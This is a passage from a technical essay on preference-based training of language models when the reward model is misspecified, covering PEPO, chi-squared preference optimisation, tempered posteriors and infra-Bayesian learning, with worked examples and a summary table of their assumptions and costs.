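where $N$ is the number of comparisons. $C_\pi$ measures how well the data cover the policy we want to compete with, whereas the known guarantees for DPO need coverage of every policy. If the data contain three responses in the proportions 49%, 49% and 2%, a policy that always gives the first has $C_\pi = 2.0$, and one that always gives the third has 50. The developer doesn't need to know $\pi_{\text{data}}$, which is often the case when other companies' models wrote the responses.

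PEPO weakens the coverage requirement but still assumes realizability, because its guarantee is tabular and assumes Bradley–Terry choices. The required sample and ensemble sizes are also large. With 1,000 prompts, 10 responses per prompt, $R=1$ and $C_\pi=4$, the formula gives about 330 million comparisons for an error of 0.1. Even for one prompt with three responses, the theorem requires 19 ensemble members at 95% confidence (own arithmetic).

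In experiments with language models, an ensemble of two or three members was enough to prevent the decline that DPO showed over several passes through the data. On AlpacaEval 2, PEPO's win rate against the initial model was 76.1% for an 8-billion-parameter Llama model and 87.2% for Mistral 7B. Chi-squared preference optimisation reached 70.7% for Llama and 82.8% for Mistral. The experiments approximated the ensemble rule token by token because exact sampling takes longer, especially when the members disagree.

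PEPO offers no protection against misspecification. With unlimited data from one source, every member of the ensemble converges to the same pseudo-true policy, so taking the lowest probability across members changes nothing. On the unbalanced three-response data, PEPO with the one-parameter class would return the same harmful policy as DPO (own derivation).

#### The chi-squared penalty

Chi-squared preference optimisation comes from *Correcting the Mythos of KL-Regularization*, the 2024 paper by Audrey Huang and colleagues. It adds a chi-squared penalty to the KL penalty. Let $\rho$ be the ratio of the trained policy's probability for a response to the reference policy's. The ideal policy then satisfies

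$$\beta\,(\rho + \log\rho) = r(x,y) - \text{a constant for the prompt},$$

while the KL penalty alone has only the $\log\rho$. If rewards lie between 0 and 1, no ratio can exceed $1+1/\beta$. At $\beta=0.1$ this is 11, compared with 22,000 under the KL penalty (own derivation).

Barla and colleagues report that the method's error bound is of order $e^{2R}\sqrt{C_\pi\log(|\Pi|/\delta)/N}$ for a policy class $\Pi$ of any form. This rate requires that the developer know $C_\pi$, that the compared responses come from the reference policy, and that $\Pi$ contain the ideal policy for the new objective. They list removing the last assumption as an open problem.

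The penalty is still useful when the reward model is wrong. Suppose a developer fits a reward with values between 0 and 1, then optimises an unrestricted policy against it with both penalties. The earlier regret bound of $2\sqrt C\,\varepsilon$ applies with $C=1+1/\beta$. Since $\varepsilon$ may include approximation error, the reward need not be realizable, although regret is measured by the new objective. For $\beta=0.1$ and $\varepsilon=0.1$, the bound is 0.66, compared with 30 under the KL penalty alone (own derivation).

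In the earlier example of a hundred responses, a policy with only a KL penalty at $\beta=0.02$ produced the overrated, worthless response 60% of the time, compared with 4.4% with both penalties at the same $\beta$. But the penalties don't depend on whether a high score is deserved, so the policy would still produce the response only 4.4% of the time if it really were the best (own arithmetic).

### Tempered posteriors

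A short calculation shows why tempering the posterior with a learning rate $\eta<1$, as Grünwald and van Ommen propose, helps when the class is misspecified. Let $q_{\bar\theta}$ be the hypothesis nearest to the truth $p$, and $q_\theta$ another one. Each observation multiplies the expected posterior odds of $\theta$ against $\bar\theta$ by

$$A(\eta) = \mathbb{E}_{p}\left[\left(\frac{q_\theta(z)}{q_{\bar\theta}(z)}\right)^{\eta}\right].$$

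If the nearest hypothesis is true, $A(1)=1$, so the odds do not grow on average. With a misspecified class, $A(1)$ can exceed 1.

Suppose response A wins 60% of the time, and the learner's hypotheses put the rate at 80% or 20%. The 80% hypothesis is closer to the truth, but with $\eta=1$ the expected odds of the 20% hypothesis against it grow by 75% per comparison. This growth comes from rare sequences in which A loses unusually often, so with only two hypotheses the learner will still almost certainly settle on 80%. With a very large number of hypotheses, however, some of the worse ones may fit the data well by chance.

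At $\eta=0.2$, the expected odds shrink by 1.7% per comparison. After 1,000 comparisons, a million wrong hypotheses like this one, each with the same prior weight as the nearest, would have combined expected odds of 0.02 (own arithmetic). The same argument works for any finite list of hypotheses if $\eta$ is small enough that $A(\eta)<1$ for every wrong one.

Tempering thus guarantees concentration on the nearest hypothesis without assuming that any hypothesis is true. However, it slows learning, and the developer has to choose $\eta$ without knowing $p$. It also cannot improve the limit. In the example with three answers and equal counts, a tempered learner still concentrates near $\theta=0.43$ and ranks the long answer first.

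### Hypotheses that describe only part of the truth

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced *infra-Bayesianism* in 2020. Each hypothesis in it is a convex set $S$ of probability distributions instead of a single one. A hypothesis can therefore be a partial description, such as "this option succeeds at least 70% of the time", which leaves everything else open. The truth only has to satisfy one of the descriptions in the class. To act on a description, the learner picks the policy with the best worst case:

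$$\max_\pi\;\min_{\mu\in S}\;\mathbb{E}_{\mu,\pi}\big[\text{utility}\big].$$

We can apply this rule to the annotators who skim and favour long answers. Suppose the developer assumes only that people's log-odds are within 0.5 of the true reward gap. Two equally good answers, one long and one short, produce log-odds of 0.5 for the long one, so the true gap could be anything from 0 to 1. The policy maximises its worst-case gain over the reference policy, minus the KL penalty. If it moves towards the long answer, the worst case is a gap of 0 and it gains nothing, so it keeps giving the long answer 50% of the time. DPO with $\beta=0.1$ gave it 99.3% of the time.

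The result depends on the baseline. Comparisons don't determine a prompt's overall level of reward, so a worst case has to be defined relative to a baseline. If the developer measured gains relative to a policy that always gives the long answer, the same rule would choose the long answer nearly every time (own derivation).

#### Learning which description holds

A learner usually has several descriptions and must find out which ones it can rely on. Suppose an assistant has 10,000 prompts to answer. A cautious style succeeds 60% of the time, while a bold style's success rate may change in any way from prompt to prompt. The bold style's rate stays between 50% and 90% under one description, and between 70% and 90% under a narrower one.

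The assistant starts with the bold style. If it ever has fewer than $0.7n-2.63\sqrt n$ successes after $n$ prompts, it switches permanently to the cautious style. When the sharper description is true, the chance that it ever switches is at most 1%, and its expected number of successes is at least 6,990. When only the weaker description is true, the expected number is at least 5,982. The regret is therefore at most 10 against the sharper description's worst-case value of 7,000, and at most 18 against the weaker one's 6,000 (own derivation). A Bayesian who assumes that the bold style has a fixed success rate has no such guarantee, because every hypothesis they consider may be false.

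The protection can lower the assistant's success rate. If the bold style always succeeds 65% of the time, the assistant will probably abandon it after a few thousand prompts and settle for 60%. The guarantee still holds, because the sharper description is false and the weaker one guarantees no more than 60%.

Kosoy's *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024) proves a regret bound for a much larger family of problems, in which the descriptions have a linear structure. Regret here is the shortfall from the worst-case value of the true description. Over $N$ rounds it grows roughly like $\sqrt N$, so the average shortfall per round goes to zero. *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) extends the theory to more general problems, including reinforcement learning with finitely many states, but does not address computational efficiency.

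The theory is still far from describing preference training. Its learners can compute their utility from what they observe, but a language model's developer only has people's choices and must assume something about how those relate to values. The developer also has to find descriptions that are both true and informative. For example, "success rates lie between 0 and 1" is true, but it guarantees only a value of zero in the worst case.

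| Approach | Assumption it drops | What it still assumes | What it promises | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agnostic bound for preference fit | The true reward is in the class | Data from a stable source | Log loss or ranking error near the best in the class | The best fit can have low true reward |
| Rating candidate policies | Any link between the candidates and the ideal policy | Ratings average out to the true reward | True reward close to the best candidate's | Many ratings; only a short list of policies |
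| Unknown link | Bradley–Terry choices | Ideal policy in the class; one link for all pairs; coverage | Convergence to the ideal policy for a KL budget | Harder training, and slow rates for some versions |
| Nash learning | A scalar reward exists | A rich preference model, or a policy class closed under the update | A policy that opponents can barely beat | Ignores the strength of preferences; must cover opponents' responses |
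| PEPO | The data cover every policy; their distribution is known | Bradley–Terry choices; tabular policies | Competes with any well-covered policy | Several models; very large sample sizes in theory |
| Chi-squared preference optimisation | The data cover every policy | Bradley–Terry choices; ideal policy in the class; responses from the reference policy | Competes with any well-covered policy | Holds back responses that deserve their high scores |
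| Tempered posterior | Some hypothesis is true | A small enough $\eta$; data from a stable source | Concentration on the nearest hypothesis | Slower learning; the nearest hypothesis can be a bad one |
| Infra-Bayesian learning | Some hypothesis describes the truth completely | Some partial description is true; the learner observes its utility | At least the worst-case value of that description, minus a regret that grows slowly | Cautious behaviour; no efficient general algorithm |
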